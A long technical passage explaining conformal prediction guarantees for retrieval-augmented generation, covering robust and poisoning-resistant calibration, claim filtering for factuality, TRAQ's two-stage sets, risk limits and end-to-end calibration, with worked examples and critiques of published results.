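Some conformal methods keep their guarantee when the input changes slightly. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) calculate the most a limited change could alter the score, and allow for it. This is easy with cosine similarity, because if the question's vector has length 1 and moves by at most r, no similarity changes by more than r. Lowering the cut-off by r therefore preserves coverage. If r is 0.05, for example, a cut-off of 0.41 becomes 0.36.

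Later work makes such bounds tighter or computes them with less work. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) applies them during calibration. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that ordinary sets fail to maintain coverage under adversarial inputs, while the robust sets maintain it. All of these methods need a limit on the size of the change. A typing error may move the question's vector only a little, but there is no natural limit on how far rewording the question can move it.

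An attacker can also corrupt the calibration data. If a language model labels the chunks, it may label an inserted document as the answer, and that document's high similarity then raises the cut-off. An attacker can corrupt the data through user feedback as well.

Zargarbashi and colleagues protect against false calibration points by assuming there are at most m of them and taking the most cautious cut-off consistent with that assumption. For a list of similarities, this is the (k + m)-th highest instead of the k-th. If up to five of the hospital's 200 values could be false, the cut-off is the 15th lowest similarity instead of the 20th lowest. Coverage is then at least 90% in the worst case and averages 92.5% if nobody has tampered with the data. If 20 or more values could be false, no finite cut-off guarantees 90% coverage.

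Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split the calibration set into parts, calculate a cut-off from each and return the chunks that pass enough of them. With five parts and a 90% target, a chunk must pass at least four of the five cut-offs. An attacker who adds, deletes or relabels one question can change only one cut-off, so the method can certify that the set returned for a particular question would stay the same. They tested this on image classification.

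The formula for the required number of votes assumes that the votes are independent, but here all five concern the same chunk. With 40 questions in each part and the ordinary rule for each cut-off, a rough calculation gives coverage of 88–89%, slightly below the target. A developer who adopts the vote should therefore measure its coverage on held-out questions with labels from a trusted source.

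## Guarantees placed on the generated answer

Even with the answer chunk in the prompt, a language model may misread it or add something it doesn't contain. Statistical guarantees at the generator stage cover the model's answer or its claims rather than the retrieved text. They need a different calibration set, in which somebody has judged the model's answers. Some methods return several answers, at least one of which is acceptable at the chosen rate. Others delete the most doubtful claims from a single answer, and some calculate an upper limit on the errors of a whole RAG system.

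### Sets of answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer the same question repeatedly until the collected answers probably include a good one. One task is writing chest X-ray reports. A report is acceptable if a program finds the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report. In the paper's example, the first two reports each describe something that isn't on the X-ray and the third is right, so three samples are enough.

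Three thresholds control the sampling:

1. The system discards an answer if its estimated quality, such as the probability that the model gave it, is too low.
2. It discards an answer that is too similar to one already in the set.
3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

Sorting one list of scores can't set three thresholds at once. Quach and colleagues instead use a procedure called Learn Then Test, which tries many combinations of thresholds on the calibration questions. For each combination it counts the questions whose set has no acceptable answer, then applies the same binomial calculation as the stricter guarantee for retrieval cut-offs. With 200 questions, α at 10% and δ at 5%, a developer testing a single combination could accept it with up to 12 failures. Testing 100 combinations gives luck 100 chances, and the simplest correction,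 dividing δ by 100, allows only seven failures. Quach and colleagues lose less by picking promising combinations on one part of the data and testing them in order on the rest. From the accepted combinations they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. The guarantee is

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where, as before, the outer probability is over calibration sets.

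The average failure rate never exceeded its target on X-ray reports, news summaries or trivia questions. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but even with a newer model, no threshold can help if none of the 20 samples is acceptable. The user also has to pick out the good answer, which a radiologist can do with three draft reports but a patient asking about a dose can't.

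A single cut-off for all questions gives uneven coverage for generated answers too. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, score every sampled answer and record the best score among the correct answers to each calibration question. These scores form the calibration list for at-least-one coverage, with answers in place of chunks. They then fit a cut-off that varies with features of the question, such as its difficulty. If the features are topic labels, the guarantee holds within each topic. In their tests, coverage was close to the target for both easy and hard questions, and the answer sets were smaller than with a single cut-off.

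The ordinary conformal rule is enough when the possible answers form a fixed list. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) turns open questions into multiple-choice ones and measures a RAG system's uncertainty by the number of options in the conformal set. More accurate systems usually had smaller sets, but this relationship did not hold when the retrieved text was irrelevant.

### Deleting doubtful claims

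In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those with low scores. A language model then joins the remaining claims into a paragraph.

For each calibration answer i, let rᵢ be the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. Keeping only claims that score above rᵢ leaves no false ones. The cut-off is the k-th smallest of these values, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as for retrieval, and the guarantee is

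P(every claim that scores above the cut-off is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is the same as for retrieval, except that a stricter target raises the cut-off to exclude false claims, rather than lowering it to include the chunk containing the answer.

Suppose a model describes the first moon landing in five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969 | 0.96 | Yes |
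| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on it | 0.93 | Yes |
| Buzz Aldrin joined Armstrong on the surface | 0.84 | Yes |
| They stayed on the surface for three days | 0.66 | No |
| Michael Collins remained in orbit | 0.58 | Yes |

Suppose also that there are 19 calibration answers. Eight contain no false claim and have a recorded value of 0. The other 11 have recorded values of 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.94.

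| Target | k | Cut-off | What remains of the moon answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.52 | All five claims, including the false one |
| 80% | 16 | 0.72 | The landing, Armstrong and Aldrin |
| 90% | 18 | 0.87 | The landing and Armstrong |
| 95% | 19 | 0.94 | The landing |
| 99% | 20 | None | Nothing |

The 60% target allows the filter to leave false claims in up to two answers in five, and it leaves one in this answer. At 80%, the filter removes the false claim, but it also removes the true claim about Collins, which scored lower. Stricter targets remove only more true claims from this answer, because the cut-off must be high enough to remove the most convincing errors in other answers.

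If at least k calibration answers are free of errors, the k-th smallest value is 0 and the filter keeps every claim. With a better model, the filter therefore deletes fewer claims at the same target, even with the same scores.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels. The best way they found to score a claim was to generate five more answers and count how many repeated it. The idea is that invented claims are less likely than correct ones to recur across answers.

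On FActScore, a set of biographies, the filter raised the share of answers without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80% and kept about half the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and kept three quarters of the claims. With only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, these shares had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between splits, as chance alone would produce. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 made far more mistakes in biographies than current models are likely to.

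The theorem holds for any series of increasingly cautious versions of an answer, as long as the last one claims nothing, so claims can be reworded instead of deleted. If confidence is low that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, the answer could say only that he was born in Kentucky. Rewording would keep more information than deletion, but Mohri and Hashimoto only delete claims in their experiments.

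This guarantee, like every guarantee from a single cut-off, is an average over questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, generated biographies of 8,516 people and grouped them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied across these groups. They then fitted a cut-off that depended on features of the question, which brought the error rate close to its target in every group. The filter then kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, on whom the model was less accurate.

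### Comparing claims with the retrieved text

These filters judge claims mainly by the model's own confidence. A RAG system also has the retrieved text to compare them with. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, use it in a method called Conformal-RAG. For a question q, a claim c and retrieved documents d, the score is

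R(c) = max over d of cos(q, d) × cos(c, d),

or 0 if all the products are negative. A claim scores high if it resembles a document that itself resembles the question. The rest of the calibration follows Mohri and Hashimoto, except that GPT-4o labels the calibration claims from a reference answer and the retrieved documents.

In one example, a user asks how soon after a cocktail it is safe to take Tylenol. One claim, that the UK's National Health Service considers a small amount of alcohol usually safe with the drug, scores 0.472. Another, that no exact waiting time exists for alcohol to leave the body, scores 0.231. At a 75% target the cut-off is 0.257, so the second claim is removed. Feng and colleagues say this claim is true but not relevant, so the score reflects relevance as well as accuracy.

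On FActScore, at an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims, while a filter based on the model's confidence removed 86.8%. Conformal-RAG therefore kept 91.1% of the claims and the filter kept 13.2%, so Conformal-RAG kept almost seven times as many, a difference of 78 percentage points. This doesn't match the abstract, which says that the method keeps "up to 60% more" claims.

Much of the gain probably comes from retrieval itself. Feng and colleagues say that the comparison system relies only on what the model learned in training, and that answers based on retrieved documents contain fewer false claims to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better the new score is at finding errors. Cosine similarity is a weak test of truth, because "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968" would be almost as similar to the chunk about the landing as the same sentence with the correct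 year.

To provide guarantees by topic, Feng and colleagues calibrate a separate cut-off for each group. They consider Cherian and colleagues' method close to impractical because it needs a new optimisation for every question. On MedLFQA, a medical benchmark made up of several datasets, the measured rates were near the target in every group, although the system was given the source dataset of each question.

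### Answers with nothing left in them

A filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything, because an answer with no claims contains no false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, by Chen and colleagues, examines this weakness. The models received reference text sufficient to answer each question, so retrieval failures did not affect the results. The questions came from FActScore, Natural Questions and MATH, a set of competition problems.

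Chen and colleagues argue that the usual measure, the share of answers without a false claim, hides how many answers are empty, and they add four other measures. Suppose a filter processes 100 answers, 80 of which contain enough correct information to answer the question. The filter removes every claim from 60 answers, leaves 30 with only correct claims and leaves 10 with a false claim. The usual measure is then 90%, because empty answers contain no false claims, but only 20 answers still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

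| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers without a false claim, including empty ones | 90% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 40% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers without a false claim | 75% |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers that still contain enough correct information | 20% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among answers that had enough before filtering | 25% |

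This filter meets a 90% target, but a user who receives a non-empty answer has a one-in-four chance of reading something false. The guarantee covers all answers together, so empty answers can offset errors in the rest. Developers should therefore report the non-empty rate alongside the factuality rate.

At high targets, every scoring method that Chen and colleagues tried on the biographies kept few of the true claims. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the 0.6-billion-parameter version did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. Asking the model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking it to reason first or to highlight evidence gave no consistent gain.

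A small model that judges whether the reference text supports a claim matched or beat the language models' ratings on the biographies. On the mathematics problems, the language models' ratings kept more of the true claims. Chen and colleagues report that the small model uses over 100 times less computation. By their estimates, it uses 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b does for a single rating, so the larger figure may include all five ratings that they average for each claim.

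The labels are a weak point in all this work. GPT-5-nano decided which claims were factual. On a set of 200 claims, it agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%. If people disagree on about a quarter of claims, a 90% guarantee that an entire answer is correct depends heavily on who labels the claims.

The trade-off also appears with a newer model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B in a system where an agent decides whether to search again. On three question-answering datasets, stricter targets raised the share of answers with full factual support, but removed more claims and left more answers empty.

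### New models and planted errors

A calibrated filter is specific to one language model. Chen and colleagues set cut-offs for Qwen3-4B's answers using either 50 examples written by GPT-4 or 50 written by Qwen3-4B itself. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality fell below the target mainly when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some scores based on textual support still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims. The same scores failed with Llama-3.2-3B. A developer who changes the language model therefore has to collect and label new answers. A retrieval cut-off doesn't need this update, because it doesn't depend on the model that writes the answer.

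Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the replacements, and the study kept only those that the model judged it could have produced. Factuality fell sharply as the share of replaced claims rose. False claims easily break the guarantee because it requires every claim left after filtering to be correct. If an answer has 20 true claims, replacing 10% of them adds two false ones. A filter that catches each one 90% of the time catches both only 81% of the time.

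Adding false claims to the calibration set restores the guarantee, but leaves many more answers empty. With 25% false claims in the test answers, calibrating on answers with 10% left factuality well below the target, while calibrating on answers with 25% reached it. The scores did not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so the only cut-off that reached the target removed both.

These tests put false claims directly into the answers, so they give little evidence of how often misleading documents would lead a model to write such claims.

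### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to delete fewer claims. The first is to combine several scores. Their algorithm learns the weights that keep the most claims after calibration, rather than the weights that best predict whether a claim is true. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a 90% target.

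The second approach is to vary the guarantee by question. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The system shows the longer answer with the lower guarantee.

One part of the data teaches the system to predict, for each question, the smallest error rate at which about 70% of the claims survive. Another part calibrates the cut-off with these varying rates. The stated probabilities are then correct on average within any chosen range I:

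P(no false claim remains, given that the stated probability is in I) = average stated probability in I

For example, among answers with a stated probability of 70–80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim. The same guarantee can hold within each topic. In the tests, stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

Labelling an answer with its probability of being correct is more honest than counting an empty answer as correct, but it doesn't make the model more reliable. Over a third of the answers labelled 63% contain an error, and the user doesn't know where. That may be acceptable for someone who will check the sources anyway, but it is much less acceptable for a patient.

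Cherian and colleagues found that their scores worked less well on biographies than on medical questions, so for biographies they guaranteed at most three false claims instead of none. They suggest this looser guarantee for requests where errors do little harm, such as a request for ten holiday ideas.

### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

Another way to keep more text is to limit the proportion of bad claims instead of requiring every claim to be correct. *CiteGuard* does this with methods that scientists use to control false alarms in genetic screening. The machine-learning conference ICML 2026 lists it as a poster without naming a track. An unrelated 2025 system, also called *CiteGuard*, finds the right paper to cite for a scientific claim.

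The method starts by assuming that a claim has no support in the retrieved text, and keeps the claim only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. A p-value measures this evidence. The standard conformal p-value for a claim c is

p(c) = (1 + number of unsupported calibration claims that score at least as high as c) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of unsupported calibration claims. With 99 of them, a claim that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.01.

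*CiteGuard* then applies one of two standard rules, Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) or Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY). For m claims, BH sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most jα/m. It keeps the claims up to that position. BY does the same after dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With illustrative p-values for the five moon claims and α at 10%, the limits are:

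| Claim | p-value | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in July 1969 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Armstrong first | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| Aldrin joined Armstrong | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.026 |
| Three days on the surface | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Collins in orbit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.044 |

BH keeps the first three claims and BY keeps none. BY is stricter because its proof allows for any dependence between claims, while the proof for BH covers only independence and some forms of positive dependence. Claims in one answer often depend on each other, since a single error in interpreting a document may make several of them wrong.

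Both rules control the false discovery rate:

E[unsupported claims kept / all claims kept] ≤ α,

where the ratio is 0 if the system keeps nothing. On FEVER and Natural Questions, with α at 10%, *CiteGuard* lowered this rate from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims.

That is far more than most of the filters above keep, but the guarantee is much weaker. If one claim in ten is unsupported and the errors are independent, only 35% of answers with ten claims are free of errors, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's filter at a 90% target would make 90% of answers error-free. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a long report whose reader will check the important claims, but not a short instruction in which every statement matters.

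"Supported" also doesn't mean "true". If the hospital's system retrieves the outdated leaflet, the old dose has full support and passes the test.

### An upper limit for a whole configuration

All the methods so far start from a target rate and calculate thresholds. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, start from a RAG system's settings, such as its retrieval model, and calculate how high its risk could be. The risk is the expected loss on a new question, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A protocol restricts the set of answers the model may generate, so that the risk belongs to one well-defined procedure. The guarantee has the form

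P(true risk of the configuration ≤ calculated limit) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets. The simplest limit of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

limit = average loss on n calibration questions + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Suppose the hospital's system answers 24 of 200 calibration questions wrongly, an average loss of 12%. With δ at 5%, the limit is 20.7%. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit of about 16.5%.

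A developer can compare configurations by their limits, but has to allow for the number of comparisons. Choosing the best of ten configurations with the same 200 questions means dividing δ by ten. If the average loss is 12%, this raises the Hoeffding limit to 23.5%. Kang and colleagues compared retrieval models this way on four datasets. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and embedding models with extra training gave the lowest risks, although these models are now old.

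The limit doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. Feng and colleagues point out that *C-RAG* analyses the risk of adjustable settings and doesn't check individual claims. A system with a 16.5% limit passes on its wrong answers unchanged and attaches the same figure to them as to the right ones.

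## Comparing and combining the two kinds of guarantee

A 90% guarantee on retrieval and a 90% guarantee on the generated answer cover different events, so they can fail on different questions. They also need different labels, and a change to the system can invalidate one without invalidating the other.

| | Retrieval guarantee | Generator-stage guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Promise at 90% | The prompt contains an answer chunk for 90% of questions | For 90% of questions, the set of answers includes a right one, or the filtered answer has no false claim |
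| Labels | The answer chunks for each calibration question | A verdict on the model's answers, or on each claim in them |
| Extra cost per question | Almost none with cosine similarity, or one reranker pass per candidate | Many sampled answers, or a score for every claim |
| What the user receives | One ordinary answer, with sources to check | Several answers, or one answer with some or all of its claims missing |
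| Remaining failures | The model misreads or ignores the chunk, or relies on an outdated one | Wrong answers surround the right one, or the filter deletes true claims |
| After a change of language model | Nothing, unless the model also scores chunks or writes queries | New answers, new verdicts and a new cut-off |
| After a change to the collection | A check of the old labels | New answers and verdicts, because the prompts have changed |

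### Right answers and answer chunks

An answer chunk in the prompt does not make the answer right, and a right answer can come without one. Suppose the hospital tests its system on 200 new questions and records where the answer chunk was each time:

| Answer chunk | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 182 | 173 | 9 | 4.5% |
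| On the candidate list, below the cut-off | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Not on the candidate list | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10.0% |

Retrieval coverage is 91%, and 90% of the answers are right, but the similarity is a coincidence. For nine questions, the system retrieved the answer chunk and still gave a wrong answer. For seven others, it answered correctly without the chunk, probably from what the model learned in training, so a user who checks the sources for those seven will find no support.

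*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) measured how much a passage matters. Its method gives each question a set of possible meanings. The set contained the right meaning for 86–91% of questions when the prompt included the relevant passage, and 76–88% when there was no passage. A corrupted passage did far more harm than a missing one. With corrupted context on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, an ordinary model's answer sets of the same size contained the right answer for only 5–35% of questions.

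### How *TRAQ* joins the two stages

*TRAQ*, the 2023 method that brought conformal prediction to RAG, calibrates each stage separately and adds the two error rates. Unlike an ordinary RAG system, it shows the language model one passage at a time:

1. The retriever fetches 20 passages and keeps those whose score passes a first cut-off. The calibration scores come from each question's annotated most relevant passage, and the error rate is α₁.
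2. For each passage it keeps, the system gives the language model the question and that passage alone, and collects 30 answers.
3. It groups answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if their word overlap is high (a ROUGE score above 0.7) or, in another version, if a second model judges that each implies the other. A group's confidence is its share of the 30 answers.
4. It keeps the groups whose confidence passes a second cut-off. The calibration scores are the confidences of the right answers when the model sees the right passage, and the error rate is α₂.
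5. It combines the groups from all the passages into one set and merges duplicates.

Suppose the second cut-off is 10%, or three answers out of 30, and two passages pass the first cut-off for the moon question. From the passage about the landing, the model answers "July 1969" 28 times and gives two other dates once each, so only "July 1969" survives. From the passage about Armstrong, which has no date, it answers "July 1969" 20 times and "1968" ten times, so the user receives both answers. The second passage adds a wrong answer, but it would have supplied the right one if the first passage had been missing.

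To prove that the error rates add, let A be the event that the retriever's set lacks the right passage, and let B be the event that the model's answer set for the right passage lacks the right answer.

1. If neither A nor B happens, the right passage is in the retriever's set and its answer set contains the right answer. The combined set includes that answer set, so it contains the right answer too.
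2. The combined set can therefore miss only if A or B happens.
3. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(miss) ≤ P(A) + P(B) ≤ α₁ + α₂.

Statisticians call the third step the union bound, or the Bonferroni correction. It does not require the two kinds of miss to be independent. Jenkins and Cardei use the same bound for their support and refutation sets.

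A developer who wants 90% overall has an error budget of 0.10 to divide. Suppose 0.04 goes to retrieval and 0.06 to the answers. With 300 calibration questions, the usual rule puts the first cut-off at the 12th lowest passage score and the second at the 18th lowest confidence. If each stage uses its whole budget, the overall miss rate depends on how the misses overlap:

| Overlap between the two kinds of miss | Questions without a right answer in the set |
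|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 10% |
| Independent | 9.8% |
| Every retrieval miss is also an answer miss | 6% |

The sum is therefore nearly exact for independent misses and wasteful when the same hard questions fail at both stages.

Any split that adds up to 0.10 is valid, but some give much smaller sets. A larger retrieval budget means fewer passages but leaves a smaller budget for the answers, so the second cut-off has to admit rarer meanings. Li and colleagues search for the best split with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how set size depends on the split and uses it to choose the next split to try. For each split, the program computes both cut-offs on a separate optimisation set and measures the average set size. The developer then takes the best split and computes the final cut-offs on the calibration set, which was not used to choose the split. With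 two stages and a fixed total, the developer has only one number to choose, so trying 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09 would probably work about as well.

### The *TRAQ* experiment

The results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on four question-answering datasets, and Llama-2-7B on all of these except BioASQ, the biomedical one. Each dataset supplied 300 calibration, 300 optimisation and 400 test questions. At a 90% target, the sets contained this many different meanings on average:

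| Dataset | GPT-3.5, no search for the split | GPT-3.5, with search | Llama-2, no search | Llama-2, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 10.3 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 10.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| TriviaQA | 5.8 | 5.9 | 122.6 | 117.9 |
| SQuAD | 14.1 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 15.1 |

The search made sets 16.2% smaller on average. This headline figure covers only the 80% and 90% targets, because the search made little difference at lower ones, and it averages the ordinary guarantee with the stricter one for a single calibration set. Based on the published averages, the reduction is about 11% for the ordinary guarantee and 18% for the stricter one. The BioASQ difference on its own could be chance, because the 8.9 has a standard deviation of 2.0 across five random seeds.

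Even the smaller sets are hard to use. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, *TRAQ* returned five names: Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. James Mason is right, but the user still has to pick him out. A set of 118 meanings, as with Llama-2 on TriviaQA, is no help. The method also takes a lot of computation. It typically kept around 15 passages, so each question needed about 450 generated answers.

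True coverage was probably lower than measured coverage because the test of correctness was loose. An answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.3 against the reference on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. By the usual formula, "James Dean" scores 0.5 against "James Mason" and would pass, as would "July 1968" against "July 1969".

Measured coverage was usually above the target. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes giving the right answer from an irrelevant passage. The proof counts every question without the right passage as a miss, but the combined set includes the model's answers from the other passages, and one of those may be right. Coverage can also be higher when retrieval and answering fail on the same questions.

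Newer models give much smaller sets, but these don't always reach the promised coverage. In Azizi's tests of sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, the sets averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 meanings at a 90% target. On three of the four datasets, they included the right answer for only 67–81% of questions. *TRAQ* had an easier test because it used only questions for which the model could produce a right answer when given the right passage.

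For questions that the model can't answer even with the right passage, Li and colleagues propose adding "I do not know" to the set. A classifier predicts whether the model will fail, with 95% accuracy on their test questions, and its cut-off is calibrated in the same way as an answerability test's. "I do not know" may then appear next to several wrong answers, and the user has to decide which to believe.

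### When all the chunks share one prompt

The first step of the proof fails for most RAG systems because they put all the chunks into one prompt. *TRAQ* calibrated its second stage on prompts containing a question and its one right passage. In a shared prompt, the model never answers from that passage alone, so the output does not include the calibrated answer set for that passage.

Suppose the hospital's model answers 94% of questions correctly when it sees only the right leaflet. In use, the prompt has eight chunks, one of them with an outdated dose, and the model is right for only 85% of the questions whose answer chunk is there. If retrieval misses 4% of questions and the model gets all of those wrong, the overall error rate is

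4% + 96% × 15% = 18.4%,

although the two budgets add up to 10%. Extra chunks can also help, for instance by explaining an abbreviation, so the real rate could be lower than the sum as well. Existing results point both ways: Zhu and colleagues' search agents did worst on multi-step questions when searches returned the most documents, while moderate filtering barely changed the answers in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests.

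The obvious fix is to calibrate the second stage on the prompts that the retriever actually builds, but the developer then has to use different questions for the two stages. In *Conformal Path Reasoning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. To answer "Where did the director of Inception study?", a program has to find Christopher Nolan and then his university. If the first cut-off removes Nolan, the second step can't reach the answer.

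The first cut-off also depends on every calibration question but not on the new question. If the second step reuses the calibration questions, its scores depend on that cut-off, so the calibration and new questions are no longer exchangeable. If the second step uses fresh questions, the first cut-off is a fixed setting that applies equally to all of them. *TRAQ* avoids the problem because its second-stage scores use the annotated passage whatever the retriever returns.

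Once the developer has judged the answers to real prompts, they can count the wrong final answers directly and do not need to add error rates.

### Calibrating the whole pipeline once

End-to-end calibration treats the system as one unit. The developer fixes the chunking, the embedding model, the candidate list, the retrieval cut-off, the prompt and the language model, then runs the calibration questions through the system and judges the final outputs. A single threshold on those outputs, such as the confidence required to give an answer, controls the error rate. A retrieval miss matters only if it leads to a bad output, so the guarantee doesn't require chunk labels or the assumption that the answer is on the candidate list.

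Feng and colleagues' claim filter works this way, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies claim filtering to a system that searches several times for one question. Its 60-question experiments use 100 random splits, each with 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing, which is very few for targets of up to 95%.

*C-RAG* also covers the whole pipeline, with all the retrieved examples in one prompt. Its limit applies to a combination of three settings: how many examples to retrieve, how many answers to generate, and how different those answers must be. The paper's typical loss is 1 minus the ROUGE score of the best answer in the generated set, so a user who sees only one of the answers could get a worse one than the limit suggests.

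Lin and colleagues calibrate once per question. Their system builds chains of linked facts and gives each question the score of the best chain ending at a right answer, or infinity if there is none. On WebQSP, a knowledge-graph benchmark, with a 70% target (the highest used), this covered 76.8% of questions with an average of 17.8 answers. An earlier method, from *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024), calibrates step by step. In the same test it covered 72.3% with an average of 98.8 answers, and on a harder benchmark it missed every target of 50% or more. With a 20% target, Lin and colleagues' method covered 50.8% of WebQSP questions, far more than ordinary calibration should give, so either many scores were tied or the calibration questions were harder than the test questions.

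Ni and colleagues treat the error rates of their steps as settings rather than simply adding them up. They try many combinations and keep those whose final answers pass a binomial test on the calibration data. This could also suit RAG with a shared prompt, since the test depends only on the outcome, provided that the stage cut-offs are set using other questions. Their theorem states that every returned answer is correct, but the proof supports only that at least one is. In their example, about the religions practised in Indonesia, the returned set contains all four right answers and two wrong ones.

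*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates once, on each question's worst stage score, instead of adding the stages' error rates. All stages succeed exactly when the worst score is within the limit, so a question that fails at two stages counts once. In *TRAQ*'s design, this could give smaller sets than adding the rates. Kotte mentions RAG but tests a three-step program that finds and classifies names in text. At a 90% target, *PASC*'s reported coverage was 96.4%, compared with 86.5% for three separate 90% calibrations. At an 80% target, *PASC*'s coverage was only 76.6%. The scores in this test measure the models' confidence in their own predictions without using the true labels, so these coverage figures don't show how often the program was right.

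### Finding the stage at fault

A single end-to-end error rate does not show which stage to repair. If it rises from 10% to 16%, the cause could be a deleted document, a worse search or a new version of the language model. Recalibrating would only make the system abstain more or delete more claims.

The developer can recover this information by labelling answer chunks for a sample of test questions, as in the hospital's table of 200. Each wrong answer falls into only one row, so the shares of 4.5%, 2.5% and 3.0% add up to the overall error rate. A better prompt or language model could mainly reduce the first share, a lower cut-off the second and a better search the third. These shares are estimates and have no guarantee. With 20 wrong answers out of 200, the overall error rate has an upper limit of about 14% at 95% confidence.

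*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of sum into a formal check. In a cascade, a cheap model answers when it is confident enough and passes other questions to a stronger one. Each question gets an accepted answer from at most one model, so the models' shares of wrong accepted answers add up to the total. Each model has its own error budget and is tested on a separate set of questions, so a failed test identifies the model at fault. The method met its budgets on three benchmarks, but the total budget of 45% is too loose for most uses. If every model declines, the system still returns its most confident answer, and errors in those answers don't count towards the budget.

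*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) also attributes errors to stages and can adjust when only one stage changes. It produces ranges for numerical predictions, so applying it to text would take further work.

### Choosing a guarantee

A retrieval guarantee is usually enough for a person who reads the sources, such as a pharmacist checking a dose. The pharmacist can notice that the model has misread a guideline or that two documents disagree, but not that a document is missing. This reasoning applies only if the retrieved set is short enough to read and people read more than the model's summary. A retrieval guarantee also needs the simplest labels and still holds if the language model changes.

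A system that answers automatically needs a guarantee on the final answer, because nobody will catch the model's mistakes. A set of answers is a poor fit, since a program usually needs a single answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the system can always pick the most confident answer in the set, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the set. Calibrating the whole pipeline to answer or abstain is better.

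The target should then be the error rate among the answers given. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, which is 2% of all questions but 20% of its answers. *BalanceRAG* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers in a system that first tries to answer without retrieval. It calibrates the thresholds for the two routes together, which is less conservative than calibrating each alone. An automatic system can still use a calibrated retrieval cut-off to keep prompts short, but the cut-off's coverage should not be reported as the system's accuracy.

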